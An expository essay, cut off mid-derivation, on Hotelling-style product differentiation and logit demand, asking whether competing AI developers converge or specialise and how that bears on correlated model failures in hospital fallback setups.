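# Do competing AI developers converge or specialise? Logit competition, product differentiation and correlated failure

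## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Product differentiation means offering goods that serve the same purpose but differ in ways some buyers care about. Since Harold Hotelling published a model of two sellers on a line in 1929, economists have asked whether competition drives rivals to make their products similar or keep them different. They often use the logit model, a formula that calculates each product's share of buyers from what the products offer. The same question now applies to companies that develop AI models. If rival developers end up with similar models, those models may also fail in the same cases.

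A hospital might use one developer's language model and keep a second developer's as a fallback. Alyx Arnett reported in the trade magazine *24x7* that some health systems have already built internal chatbots for documentation, messaging and parts of decision support. Bruce (2026) reports in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* that health IT leaders now design an AI tool's off switch before the tool launches. Once somebody uses the switch, staff or another model must take over the work.

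If the first developer's servers go down, the fallback model only has to be running. But failures include more than outages. Duke University (2026) cites guidance from the Coalition for Health AI and the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, that counts unsafe recommendations, degraded performance and near-misses as patient safety events. A model that recommends the wrong dose gives no sign of the error, so a second model helps only if someone shows it the same chart and it returns a different answer. In both cases, the hospital benefits from paying for the fallback only when the fallback works and the main model doesn't.

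### What "one model" can mean

People who worry that everyone will end up depending on "one model" may have quite different situations in mind.

One developer might take the whole market. The others give up or shrink to nothing, and the hospital has no fallback to buy.

Several developers might instead stay in business and sell nearly identical models. The hospital then has contracts with two companies, but if both trained their models on much the same data to please much the same customers, the second contract gives less protection than it appears to.

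The products might also differ but share an underlying model. Suppose the hospital buys a note-writing tool from one vendor and a triage tool from another. If both vendors built on the same model, a flaw in it could affect both notes and triage at the same time.

Market shares would reveal a single dominant developer, but not near-identical models or a shared base. Someone has to compare what the models do and trace their suppliers, and hospitals are often badly placed to trace suppliers. According to the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), healthcare organisations often can't see all the AI components that reach them through subcontractors, offshore development and open-source software, and many work from incomplete or outdated vendor lists. The guide recommends an active inventory to identify hidden dependencies.

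### The logit formula

Suppose each product i offers buyers a utility u_i, a single number for everything about the offer that the seller can observe, price included. Logit demand gives product i the share

s_i = exp(u_i/μ) / Σ_j exp(u_j/μ)

where the sum runs over all the products on sale. The parameter μ is the choice noise: the size of the part of buyers' tastes that the seller cannot observe.

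If two competing products have utilities of 1 and 0 and μ = 0.25, the better one gets 1/(1 + e^−4), or about 98 percent of buyers. If μ rises to 2 and the utilities stay the same, its share falls to 1/(1 + e^−0.5), or about 62 percent. Its share approaches 100 percent as μ approaches zero, and 50 percent as μ grows without limit.

The formula comes from a model of individual buyers. Each buyer values product i at u_i + με_i and takes the product with the highest total. The ε terms are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a draw below t is exp(−e^−t). Fix ε_i at some value t. The buyer picks product i if every rival's draw ε_j falls below t + (u_i − u_j)/μ, and the probability of that is a product of Gumbel terms, one for each rival. Multiply by the density of ε_i at t, which is e^−t exp(−e^−t), and integrate over t. The exponents add up, leaving

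∫ e^−t exp(−S e^−t) dt, where S = Σ_j exp((u_j − u_i)/μ).

Substituting z = e^−t turns this into the integral of exp(−Sz) from zero to infinity. That equals 1/S, which is the logit share.

Two features of the formula will matter for AI models. Only the ratio u/μ appears in it, so sales data alone cannot distinguish strong preferences with a lot of noise from weak preferences with little. Bierlaire's *Note on the scale parameter* makes this point about a version in which μ multiplies utility, so its μ is the inverse of the one used here. A value of μ can therefore be interpreted only relative to the units of utility. If utility is measured in dollars, so is μ.

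The other feature, which is more of a problem, is that the formula treats every product as an equally close substitute for every other, apart from differences in u, because the noise terms are independent. Anderson (2005), in *Product Differentiation*, calls this global competition. If three products have equal utilities, each gets a third of the buyers, even if two of them are the same model under different brand names. Real buyers might well regard those two as one product, with half choosing it and half choosing the third.

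### Variety in taste, or mistakes

On one reading, the noise is real variety in what buyers want. Two hospitals with the same budget want different things from a model, for reasons its developer can't see, and each picks what suits it. Daniel McFadden, who developed the multinomial logit for economics, described it this way in Access Magazine, writing that a distribution of tastes across people produces probabilities of choice that depend on prices and attributes. Anderson and de Palma (1992) likewise write of differences in consumer tastes in *The Logit as a Model of Product Differentiation*.

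The second interpretation is that the noise is error. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (Manski and Sheshinski, 2023) supposes that people measure the utility of each option with a random error and then choose whichever looks best. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities follow the same logit formula. For example, a hospital might pick the worse AI model because a week-long trial happened to give misleading results.

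For a seller with a given μ, it does not matter whether the noise in buyers' choices comes from sincere preferences or from mistakes. The seller's profit is its margin per sale, times its share, times the number of buyers. None of these depends on the reason for the noise, so the same prices and positions are profitable in both cases. Laibson and Gabaix (2004), in *Competition and Consumer Confusion*, found that firms can charge high mark-ups even in very competitive markets when buyers evaluate products with noise. Sincere loyalty can support high mark-ups in the same way.

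For buyers the difference is large. If the noise is taste, it belongs in their welfare, and a buyer's average benefit is the expected value of the highest u_j + με_j. The probability that this maximum falls below x is exp(−e^(−x/μ) Σ_j exp(u_j/μ)), which is again a Gumbel distribution, shifted by μ ln Σ_j exp(u_j/μ). With the noise centred on zero, that shift is the average benefit. Greene's lecture slides, *Discrete Choice Modeling*, give the same "log sum" and convert it to money by dividing by the marginal utility of income. If the noise is error, buyers get only the true utility of what they picked, on average Σ_i s_i u_i. For the two products with utilities 1 and 0:

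| μ | Share of the better product | Average benefit if noise is taste | Average benefit if noise is error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 98% | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 73% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 62% | 1.95 | 0.62 |

The two right-hand columns move in opposite directions. Manski and Sheshinski prove the general result that, when the random terms in logit choice are interpreted as errors, welfare never rises as the errors grow.

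Comparing buyers with different amounts of noise is a little artificial, so we can instead keep μ at 2 and withdraw the weaker product. Everyone now takes the better one, for an average benefit of 1. If the noise was taste, buyers have lost almost half their benefit, since 38 percent of them preferred the withdrawn product. If it was error, their average benefit has risen from 0.62 to 1. A regulator with only sales figures couldn't tell whether the noise was taste or error. In Manski and Sheshinski's example of three stores and three buyers on a line, the best number of stores to allow also depends on how badly people err. It is one when the errors are very large and three when they are small.

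More data of the same kind may not settle it. Patel (2025), in *Price-Based Attention and Welfare*, studies buyers who all share one preference but ignore anything priced above a personal threshold. When choosing between two goods, these buyers can produce any sales pattern that a standard model of varied tastes can, but price rises hurt them more than that model implies. Most markets presumably contain both taste and error. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) models the two separately, with one term for differences in people's preferences and others for noise in their decisions, and allows the terms to be correlated.

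The claim that sellers don't care which reading is right assumes that they can't change μ. But a seller who can confuse or educate buyers can change the error part of μ, and whether confusing them is profitable depends on their tastes. Hefti, Liu and Schmutzler (2022) show in *Preferences, Confusion and Competition* that when tastes are polarised, firms prefer to inform buyers fully.

### Position and distance

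The logit formula takes each u_i as given. Models of position explain where it comes from. A position is where a product sits in the space of attributes that sellers can observe, and the simplest such space is a line of length 1. For AI models the line might run from an assistant that flags every doubt to one that answers briefly and commits itself. Buyers have positions as well, at their ideal product, and they lose something when the product they buy sits elsewhere. That loss is the distance cost. A buyer at x who pays price p_i for a product at y_i gets

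u_i = v − p_i − c|x − y_i|

where v is the value of a perfect match. Some models use a quadratic loss, t(x − y_i)², in place of the linear one. Small mismatches then cost almost nothing and large ones a great deal.

Suppose a buyer at 0.3 chooses between two equally priced products at 0.25 and 0.75, with c = 2. The distance costs are 0.1 and 0.9, so the nearer product leads by 0.8. With μ = 0.25, about 96 percent of buyers at that position choose it. With μ = 2, only about 60 percent do, so its developer gains much less by moving close to them. With a quadratic loss and t = 2, the distance costs would be 0.005 and 0.405, and the lead would be only 0.4.

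Rivals converge when they choose the same or nearly the same position on the line, and specialise when they choose clearly different positions. Two products at the same position can still divide the market, because buyers may see differences between them that the line leaves out. Convergence is therefore a claim about observable attributes.

Distance along such a line is horizontal differentiation, which means that buyers disagree about which product is best when all are sold at cost. Anderson gives the example of a grocery in Charlottesville, Virginia, with 118 varieties of hot pepper sauce. Under vertical differentiation, all buyers rank the products in the same order, though some will pay more than others for the better one. Accuracy is roughly vertical, since all hospitals want fewer wrong doses, while tone and caution are closer to horizontal. A model has attributes of both sorts, so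 a developer that falls behind on accuracy might still find buyers who like its model's tone or level of caution.

To predict where developers end up, economists look for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no firm gains by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium need not be good for buyers, or even for the firms. It depends on what the firms can choose. Sellers with fixed prices face a different problem from sellers who pick a position knowing that a price war may follow. Noise in buyers' choices also affects the equilibrium. De Palma, Thisse and colleagues (1985) argued in *The Principle of Minimum Differentiation Holds under Sufficient Heterogeneity* that enough variety in tastes brings rivals together at the centre.

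### Failing together

Correlated failure means that several models fail on the same input, or at the same time, more often than they would if their failures were independent. It is different from frequent failure. Suppose the hospital's two models each get 500 of 10,000 cases wrong. If the errors are independent, the second model will fail on about 5 percent of the first one's 500 failures, so both will be wrong in about 25 cases. If they fail on exactly the same cases, both will be wrong in all 500 and the fallback will correct none of the first model's errors, even though each model's error rate is unchanged.

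Now give the hospital two much worse models, each wrong in 2,000 cases, but independently. Both are wrong in about 400. On the narrow question of how often the fallback is wrong too, the bad pair beats the good pair that always fails together. (No sensible hospital would choose it on those grounds, since its main model would make four times as many errors.)

The error correlation, ρ, measures how strongly two models tend to fail together. It is 0 when their failures are independent and 1 when they always fail together. Joint-failure formulas combine ρ with each model's own failure rate.

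A high ρ can result from difficult inputs as well as from a shared flaw. A smudged scan may be unreadable to any person or model, in which case switching developers won't help. But if both models learned the same mistaken rule from the same textbook, switching to one with a different training history might help.

The question has two parts. The first is whether competition makes AI developers converge or specialise, and how far that depends on choice noise, distance costs and prices. The second is whether models positioned far apart fail on different cases or share weaknesses. An answer to one part doesn't settle the other. A note-writing tool and a triage tool can be positioned far apart yet share a base model, and two developers can compete for the same buyers with models that have no data or code in common.

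## 1929 to 1979: two sellers on a line, first together and then apart

Economists before Hotelling had trouble explaining how two rival sellers could settle on a price. Joseph Bertrand objected in 1883 that if two owners of mineral springs sell identical water, either can take all the other's customers by charging slightly less. The other then cuts his price too, and the price falls until neither makes a profit. Hotelling (1929), in *Stability in Competition*, thought real business was different because customers don't all leave over a small difference in price. Some live nearer to one shop, some like the way its owner does business, and some stay because he is "a relative or a fellow Elk or Baptist".

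To represent this, he placed buyers evenly along a line, which could be a town's Main Street or a transcontinental railroad. Each buyer buys one unit and pays to carry it home. The line can also represent a product quality, such as sourness in his example of two cider merchants.

### Fixed prices

Hotelling's sellers set their own prices, but the pull toward the middle is easiest to see when both must charge the same price. Suppose also that there is no choice noise, so every buyer goes to the nearer seller.

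If seller A is at 0.2 and seller B is at 0.7, the halfway point between them is 0.45, so A serves 45 percent of buyers and B serves 55 percent. If A moves to 0.3, the halfway point moves to 0.5 and A serves half the market. A loses no buyers by moving, because those on its left still have no nearer seller. A can keep moving to 0.69, where it serves 69.5 percent.

B now does best by jumping to A's other side, where at 0.68 it serves 68.5 percent of the market. A can then jump over B in the same way, and each seller keeps moving to just beside the other, on the side with more buyers. The jumping stops when both stand at 0.5 with half the market each. A seller who moved from there to 0.6 would serve only 45 percent.

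This argument does not use the distance cost c. *Spatial competition with unit-demand functions* (Fournier, Van der Straeten and Weibull, 2020) explains that two sellers converge whenever the distance cost rises with distance. If buyers are unevenly spread, the sellers meet at the median buyer, who has half of the others on each side. Newsagents and pharmacies often sell at prices that someone else sets, and free chatbots are also a fixed-price market, with a price of zero. Political scientists know the same result as the median voter theorem. Hotelling applied his reasoning to the Republicans and Democrats, whose platforms he thought had become almost identical.

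The argument assumes that everyone buys something. Suppose instead that buyers won't accept a product more than 0.2 from their ideal. Two sellers at 0.5 then reach only the buyers between 0.3 and 0.7, and each gets 20 percent of the market. If one moves to 0.7, it serves the buyers from 0.6 to 0.9, or 30 percent.

Fournier and colleagues work out when this matters for buyers who cluster around a central peak. A seller who moves away from the peak gains a strip of buyers at the outer edge of its reach and loses a strip half as wide in the middle. The move therefore gains it buyers overall if the outer strip is more than half as densely populated as the middle. The sellers stay together at the peak only if buyers will travel far enough that the outer edge of each seller's reach lies where buyers are sparse.

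### Three sellers or more

Eaton and Lipsey (1972), in *The Principle of Minimum Differentiation Reconsidered*, found that convergence at fixed prices also requires exactly two sellers. Osborne and Pitchik (1986), in *The Nature of Equilibrium in a Location Model*, give the short proof. If the seller furthest to the left stands alone, it gains by moving toward its neighbour, as A did above. In equilibrium, then, the sellers furthest to the left and right must each share a position with another seller. Three sellers can do this only by all standing at one point. But if that point is the middle, each gets a third of the buyers and could get almost half by taking a small step to either side.

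Suppose C takes that step, to 0.51, and A steps to 0.49. Each gets 49.5 percent of buyers, and B, still at 0.5, gets the remaining 1 percent. B then jumps to the outside of one of its rivals, which leaves that rival in the middle with few buyers. One of the three can always gain by moving, so no arrangement lasts.

Four sellers are in equilibrium with two at 1/4 and two at 3/4. Five are in equilibrium with two at 1/6, one at 1/2 and two at 5/6, and six or more have many possible equilibria. But Osborne and Pitchik note that with five or more sellers, equilibrium disappears if the density of buyers curves even slightly in the same direction, upward or downward, along the whole line.

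They therefore let sellers choose positions at random. Sellers who rely on separate, unreliable market surveys will look random to each other even if they choose deliberately. In one equilibrium, three sellers each pick a point between 1/4 and 3/4, with every point equally likely. As the number of sellers grows, the distribution of their positions approaches that of the buyers. So even at fixed prices, a market with many sellers should have products spread across the line, with most of them where most of the buyers are.

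### What goes wrong when sellers set prices

Now let the two sellers choose prices after they have taken their positions. A stands at distance a from the left end and B at distance b from the right end. Production costs nothing, and distance cost is linear. The buyer at x is indifferent between them if

p₁ + c(x − a) = p₂ + c(1 − b − x)

A serves everyone to the left of this buyer, a share of

x = (1 + a − b)/2 + (p₂ − p₁)/(2c)

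A's profit is p₁x. For a given p₂, it is highest at p₁ = [p₂ + c(1 + a − b)]/2, and B's best price has the same form with a and b swapped. Solving the two equations together gives Hotelling's prices:

p₁ = c[1 + (a − b)/3] and p₂ = c[1 − (a − b)/3]

A's profit is then (c/2)[1 + (a − b)/3]², which rises with a. B's profit likewise rises with b, so each seller wants to move toward the other. Hotelling concluded that buyers everywhere face "an excessive sameness", and gave shoes, cider, and Methodist and Presbyterian churches as examples. Later economists called the general claim the Principle of Minimum Differentiation.

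Oddly, when a = b, both prices equal c whether the sellers stand at opposite ends of the line or a few steps apart. Competition apparently gets no fiercer as they move closer together.

d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse (1979), in *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"*, found the mistake. The profit formula holds only while some buyers between the two sellers go to each of them, and it leaves out the option of taking the whole market. Suppose A and B stand at 0.4 and 0.6, both charging c and earning c/2. If A cuts its price to just under 0.8c, a buyer at B's door saves money by travelling the extra 0.2 to A. So does every buyer beyond B, since each of them also has exactly 0.2 further to go. A's profit jumps from 0.5c to almost 0.8c.

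For any symmetric pair of positions, A can capture every customer by pricing just below 2ac. This earns more than the ordinary profit of c/2 whenever a is greater than 1/4. B then has no customers and will cut its price. But the sellers can't settle at any equal price below c either, because each would gain by raising its own a little. d'Aspremont and colleagues proved that no pair of prices is stable when symmetric sellers stand between the quarter points, unless they stand at the same place, where the price is zero. Hotelling had introduced distance to avoid Bertrand's price war, but it doesn't prevent one when the sellers are close together.

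Hotelling had noticed part of the problem. In one footnote he gave different prices for some sellers who stand close together, and in another he calculated that B should stop a little short of A. He attributed this to a simplification in the model and kept his conclusion. The 1979 proof rules out his substitute prices as well.

Pitchik and Osborne (1987), in *Equilibrium in Hotelling's Model of Spatial Competition*, let the sellers randomise their prices and calculated that the two would stand about 0.27 of the line's length from opposite ends. Each seller usually charges a price from a high range and occasionally one from a lower range, like a shop holding a sale.

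That puts them just inside the zone where no pair of fixed prices is stable, and far from the middle. Xefteris (2013), in *Hotelling was Right*, points out that the 0.27 result was computed, and that its discoverers had proved only that it was an approximate equilibrium. Xefteris proves that the original game also has an equilibrium in which both sellers choose the same position. So the original assumptions don't determine whether sellers end up together or apart.

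### Positions first, prices second

d'Aspremont and colleagues wanted a version as close as possible to the original in which stable prices always exist. They made distance cost quadratic, so that a buyer at x loses t(x − a)² by going to A. A price cut by A can no longer sweep up everyone beyond B at once, because the further a buyer is beyond B, the more the trip to A costs compared with the trip to B. (Rising marginal distance costs don't guarantee stable prices in general. The same paper mentions a counterexample.)

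The derivation starts from the last step, as the sellers do when they choose positions. They look ahead to the prices that each pair of positions will produce. Write g = 1 − a − b for the gap between them. The indifferent buyer satisfies

p₁ + t(x − a)² = p₂ + t(1 − b − x)²

The x² terms cancel, and A's share is

x = (1 + a − b)/2 + (p₂ − p₁)/(2tg)

The gap now appears in the denominator. When the sellers are close, a small price difference moves many buyers. A's best price is p₁ = [p₂ + tg(1 + a − b)]/2, B's has the same form, and together they give

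p₁ = tg[1 + (a − b)/3] and p₂ = tg[1 + (b − a)/3]

Both prices fall to zero as the gap closes. At these prices A's share is p₁/(2tg), so its profit is

π₁ = t(1 − a − b)(3 + a − b)²/18

To see whether A wants to move inward, differentiate with respect to a:

∂π₁/∂a = −t(3 + a − b)(1 + 3a + b)/18

This is negative for every pair of separate positions. A always gains by moving toward its own end, and B does too, so they finish at 0 and 1, each charging t and earning t/2. In the earlier example of a line of AI assistants, one would flag every doubt and the other would commit itself to brief answers. (Kilani and de Palma (2023), in *Spatial multiproduct competition*, give the 1979 price as a quarter of this. That is the price for two sellers on opposite sides of a circle.)

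An example shows why sellers move to the ends of the line. Suppose A is at 1/4 and B is at 3/4. Each charges 0.5t, serves half the market and earns 0.25t. If A moved to 0 and prices stayed fixed, its share would fall to 37.5 percent and its profit to about 0.19t. But the wider gap lets both sellers raise their prices, A to about 0.69t and B to about 0.81t. B's higher price sends some buyers back to A, so A's share falls only to 46 percent and its profit rises to about 0.32t.

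Sellers therefore face a trade-off. Moving closer to the middle wins a seller more customers at any given prices, but moving apart lets both sellers charge more by reducing price competition. Kilani and de Palma describe the trade-off in these terms. If prices are fixed, only the incentive to move inward remains, whereas if costs rise with the square of distance, the incentive to move apart is stronger wherever the sellers stand.

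Neither outcome suits buyers' locations well. Hotelling had worked out that the positions with the lowest total distance cost are 1/4 and 3/4, where nobody is more than 1/4 from a seller. He counted the failure to reach them as a point for socialism, since publicly run shops could simply stand there. The same positions are best under quadratic costs:

| Positions | Price | Profit of each seller | Average distance cost | Average price plus distance cost |
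|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | t | 0.50t | 0.083t | 1.083t |
| 1/4 and 3/4 | 0.50t | 0.25t | 0.021t | 0.521t |
| Both at 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0.083t | 0.083t |

Sellers at the two ends impose the same distance cost as sellers who share the middle, four times the minimum. Buyers also care about price, so they would put both sellers at 1/2, where the lower prices would more than make up for the poorer match. A planner who treats the price as a transfer from buyers to sellers would choose the quarter points. Specialisation by competing firms is therefore no evidence that they are serving varied tastes well, since they may have moved apart mainly to keep prices up.

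The result that sellers move all the way to the ends depends on the particular assumptions of the 1979 model. *Product differences and prices* (d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse, 1983) makes a weaker claim that holds much more widely: sellers who compete on price will keep at least some distance from each other. If their products are identical, Bertrand's price war drives both profits to zero. So if a seller can earn a profit at a distance from its rival, and that profit changes smoothly as the seller moves, it must start to fall at some point on the way to the rival's position. The argument doesn't determine how far apart the sellers will stay.

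The 1983 argument requires buyers to treat two products at the same position as identical, so that the cheaper one takes every sale. In 1985, de Palma, Thisse and colleagues removed that condition by adding noise to buyers' choices, and showed that sellers can then return to the centre even when they are free to change their prices.

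## 1985: how choice noise brings rivals back together

Two sellers at 0.4 and 0.6 on Hotelling's line can't keep a stable price, because either could take all the other's customers with a modest price cut. That works only if every buyer beyond the rival switches at the same moment. De Palma and colleagues supposed instead that buyers also have tastes the sellers can't observe, so that some switch early, some late and some never. They kept the line and the linear distance cost c, allowed any number of firms n, and gave the firms logit demand. A buyer at x picks firm i with probability proportional to

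exp[(−p_i − c|x − y_i|)/μ]

Suppose μ = 0.5c, production costs nothing, and both sellers charge c. If seller A cuts its price to just under 0.8c, which would win it the whole market without noise, its share rises only from 50 to 60 percent and its profit falls from 0.5c to 0.48c. Anderson notes that unobserved tastes can restore a stable price in Hotelling's original model, and can also restore minimum differentiation, even when firms set their own prices.

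In the 1985 result, n firms locate at the centre and charge more than their costs when tastes vary enough. The variation required depends on the number of firms, the shape of the distance cost, and above all what the firms expect to happen to prices.

### When prices are fixed

If three firms are at the centre charging the same price and one moves to 0.65, it gets closer to the 35 percent of buyers to its right and further from the 50 percent on the left half of the line. With μ = 0.1c, its share rises from 33 to 69 percent in the first group and falls from 33 to 10 percent in the second. The first group is smaller, but the gain per buyer is enough larger than the loss that the firm's total share rises to 34.6 percent. With μ = 0.25c, the two shares are 48 and 22 percent and the total falls to 32.5 percent, so the firm would have done better to stay at the centre.

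For the general case, put n − 1 firms at 1/2 and the remaining one at 1/2 + h, where h is small and positive. Let d be the distance cost a buyer saves by choosing the firm that moved instead of one of the others. The probability of choosing it is

P(d) = 1/[1 + (n − 1) exp(−d/μ)]

For the half of buyers to the left of 1/2, d = −ch. For those to the right of 1/2 + h, who make up 1/2 − h of the market, d = +ch. In the strip between, d climbs steadily from −ch to +ch and averages zero. The average saving over the whole line is therefore

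−ch/2 + (1/2 − h)ch = −ch²

and the average of d² is c²h², ignoring smaller terms. Near d = 0 the choice probability is approximately

P(d) ≈ 1/n + [(n − 1)/n²] [d/μ + (1 − 2/n) d²/(2μ²)]

Averaging this over all buyers gives the firm's share:

S(h) ≈ 1/n + [(n − 1)/n²] (ch²/2μ) [(c/μ)(1 − 2/n) − 2]

There is no term in h alone, so the centre is always a flat point of the share curve. Whether it is a peak or a trough depends on the second derivative at h = 0, which has the sign of the last bracket. The firm loses by moving if the bracket is negative, and the centre therefore holds when

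μ ≥ (c/2)(1 − 2/n)

*Intrinsic Geometry and the Stability of Minimum Differentiation* (Labarthe and Kerzreho, 2025) reaches the same threshold by a more general method and also gives a formula for distance costs that rise faster than distance. When a mismatch of length y costs ty², the formula reduces to μ ≥ (t/6)(1 − 2/n). The average saving from a move is still −th², but buyers near the middle care little which way the firm moved, so the average of d² is a third as large as with linear costs.

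| Number of firms | Least μ/c, linear distance cost | Least μ/t, quadratic distance cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.17 |

A product that is better by μ wins 73 percent of buyers in a two-way choice. At the threshold for three firms with linear costs, a product has that advantage when it is closer to the buyer by a sixth of the line. With very many firms, it has to be closer by half the line.

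The more firms there are, the more noise it takes to keep them at the centre, because a small firm has more to gain from moving than a large one. If ten firms share the centre, each has 10 percent of every group of buyers. A firm that moves can lose at most 10 percentage points among the buyers it leaves behind, but could gain up to 90 among those it approaches. Two firms each start with half of every group, so gains and losses per buyer are the same size. With μ = 0.1c, moving to 0.65 would raise one of the two firms' share from 50 to 82 percent on one side and cut it from 50 to 18 percent on the other. More buyers are on the losing side, so its total share falls to 45 percent. Noise makes buyers respond less to any given advantage, until gains and losses per buyer are nearly equal for small firms too. The number of buyers on each side then decides whether a move gains share, and the centre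 is the best position.

The threshold comes from considering small moves away from the centre, but under linear costs, a firm that would lose by making a small move would also lose by making a larger one.

Some later summaries misreport the result. Eiselt, in *A Hotelling Model with Differential Weights and Moving Costs*, writes that in these models two facilities will not cluster at the centre for any degree of heterogeneity. In fact, two firms always cluster at fixed prices, because with n = 2 the bracket equals −2 whatever the value of μ. *Hotelling Games with Random Tolerance Intervals* (2019) overstates the clustering by placing all the players at the centre without mentioning how much noise that requires.

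The result also depends on positions lying on a line, which has a middle. On a circle, a firm that moves a distance h gets closer to half the buyers and further from the other half, so its average saving is zero rather than −ch². The −2 in the bracket disappears, and for three or more firms the remainder is positive at any level of noise. Labarthe and Kerzreho prove that three or more firms on a circle never all share a position. They suggest that attributes like season or brand styling may be circular, since they have no middle position.

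### Whether buyers want the firms at the centre

When firms crowd at the centre, some buyers have to travel a long way. Labarthe and Kerzreho conclude that this crowding is never the best arrangement for society as a whole. However, their proof uses the distance from each buyer to the nearest firm, and under logit demand many buyers buy from a different one.

Suppose the n firms spread out slightly around the centre, with an average squared displacement of v. If buyers ignored position, their average distance cost would rise by cv. But they choose firms that have moved closer to them more often, and the benefit depends on what the noise is. If it is taste, the average benefit (the log sum) rises by c²v/(2μ). If it is error, buyers' true utility rises by c²v/μ.

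Buyers gain from firms moving slightly apart whenever μ is below c/2 if the noise in their choices reflects taste, and whenever μ is below c if it reflects error. The limit is higher for error because a buyer who leans toward the nearer firm out of taste gives up some unobserved quality of the other firm, while a buyer who was guessing gives up nothing.

At fixed prices, firms stay together whenever μ is at least (c/2)(1 − 2/n). Two firms therefore never separate, although buyers would prefer some separation whenever μ is below c/2. With ten firms and noise that reflects taste, the gap is small, because firms stay together once μ reaches 0.40c and buyers are content with that once μ reaches 0.50c. Convergence at fixed prices can therefore be a market failure or a sensible response to buyers who care mostly about other things, and the number of firms matters as much as the noise.

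### Below the threshold

When μ is too low, gathering at the centre is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms may not settle anywhere else. For example, without noise, three firms have no equilibrium in definite positions. *On existence of location equilibria in the 3-firm Hotelling problem* (Ginsburgh, de Palma and Thisse, 1987) adds varied tastes to this case.

When μ = 0.1c, which is below the threshold of 0.17c, the small amount of noise eases the old problem of the squeezed middle firm but does not solve it. If one firm is in the middle and the others are at equal distances on either side, the outer firms stop wanting to move when they reach about 0.35 and 0.65. The middle firm then has only 26 percent of buyers. It could get 28 percent by jumping to either neighbour's position, but that would leave the firm on the other side with a large territory to itself and start all the firms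 moving again.

Labarthe and Kerzreho simulated larger numbers of firms that adjust their prices and positions step by step in whatever direction raises profit. On the line, the firms stayed together when noise was above the predicted level and separated when it was below. With little noise, five firms formed two pairs with a single firm between them, each group in the middle of its own third of the line. These are also the equilibrium positions for five firms without noise.

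These simulations are good evidence about when clustering at the centre stops being stable, but weaker evidence that the separated positions are equilibria. A firm that only takes small steps would never discover the kind of jump that destabilises the three-firm case.

### When firms choose prices too

Now let the firms at the centre set their own prices. Every buyer is equally far from all of them, so distance cancels out of the logit formula and only price differences remain. If a firm with share s raises its price slightly, its share falls at the rate s(1 − s)/μ. Write k for the cost of serving one buyer. The firm's profit, (p − k)s, is highest when the extra revenue from the buyers who stay matches the margin on those who leave:

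s = (p − k) s(1 − s)/μ, or p − k = μ/(1 − s)

With n equal firms s is 1/n, and each charges

p − k = μn/(n − 1)

Two firms at the same position charge 2μ above cost, three charge 1.5μ and ten charge 1.11μ. As the number of firms grows, the margin falls toward μ but never below it. Labarthe and Kerzreho derive the same margin and point out that having many competitors is not enough to bring prices down to cost. Profit per firm does shrink, because more firms share the market. With n firms and one unit of buyers, each firm earns μ/(n − 1).

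Bertrand's price war occurs only in the special case μ = 0. When μ is positive, a firm can match its rivals on every attribute it observes and still have customers who prefer its product. This removes the 1979 objection to minimum differentiation.

For small changes, letting a firm adjust its price and position together does not affect whether it wants to leave the centre. A slight change in price has no first-order effect on a central firm's incentive to move, and a slight move has no first-order effect on its best price. The two decisions can therefore be tested separately, and the test for position is the same as when prices are fixed.

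Even with two firms, a large change in location and price can raise a firm's profit when noise is low, although Labarthe and Kerzreho describe the two-firm centre as globally stable at every level of noise. Suppose μ = 0.05c and both firms are at the centre, each charging 0.1c above cost and earning 0.05c. If one moves to 0.7 and doubles its margin to 0.2c, it loses nearly everyone on the left half of the line. It keeps 88 percent of the buyers to its right, who have no other firm nearby, and about a quarter of those between the two firms. Its share drops to 32 percent, but its profit rises to 0.064c. Such moves stop being profitable at a μ somewhere between 0.08c and 0.09c.

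The general reason is that a firm with a higher price has a smaller share, and smaller firms gain more from moving. For a firm whose share at the centre is s, whatever its price, the fixed-price test becomes

(c/μ)(1 − 2s) ≤ 2

If μ is at least c/2, this holds for every possible s. The centre is then the firm's best position at any price, and the best price at the centre is the one already found. So μ ≥ c/2 is enough for any number of firms.

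The 1985 paper's condition is stricter. Labarthe and Kerzreho report that μ must be at least the distance cost times the length of the line, which here means μ ≥ c. Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary for firms to stay at the centre. The example suggests that two firms stay there at much lower levels of noise than either condition requires.

### Positions first, prices second

In that game each firm takes its rival's price as given when it moves, whereas firms in the 1979 model look ahead to the prices that will follow.

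Economists disagree about which version is more realistic. The usual argument for putting positions first is that prices are easier to change. This makes sense for a shop building but less so for a product's colour, as Labarthe and Kerzreho remark, and they add that firms which repeatedly revise both position and price are in effect choosing them together. An AI developer could be in either situation. It might change a model's tone with new instructions, but changing what the model is good at could require months of training.

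The choice matters because noise has to work harder when firms look ahead. To see how much harder, take two firms and the quadratic distance cost t of the 1979 model. Firm B stays at 1/2 and firm A moves to 1/2 + h. A buyer who stands a distance z to the right of the centre saves

d = t(2hz − h²)

by choosing A over B, where z is negative for buyers on the left. Over the whole line, d averages −th² and d² averages t²h²/3, again leaving out smaller terms.

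The first step is to find how strongly buyers respond to price. An individual buyer's response is proportional to P(1 − P), which is greatest, at 1/4, for someone equally likely to choose either firm. Once A has moved, most buyers lean one way or the other. Their average response is

W ≈ (1/4)[1 − t²h²/(12μ²)]

which is lower than before. If A's share is S, the best margins for the two firms are

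p_A = μS/W and p_B = μ(1 − S)/W

A's share in turn depends on how well placed it is and on the price difference:

S ≈ 1/2 − (th² + p_A − p_B)/(4μ)

Subtracting one margin from the other gives p_A − p_B ≈ 4μ(2S − 1). Putting this into the equation for S and solving, A ends up charging (2/3)th² less than B, and its share is 1/2 − th²/(12μ). A's profit is p_A times S, or μS²/W, which comes to

π_A ≈ μ + h²[t²/(12μ) − t/3]

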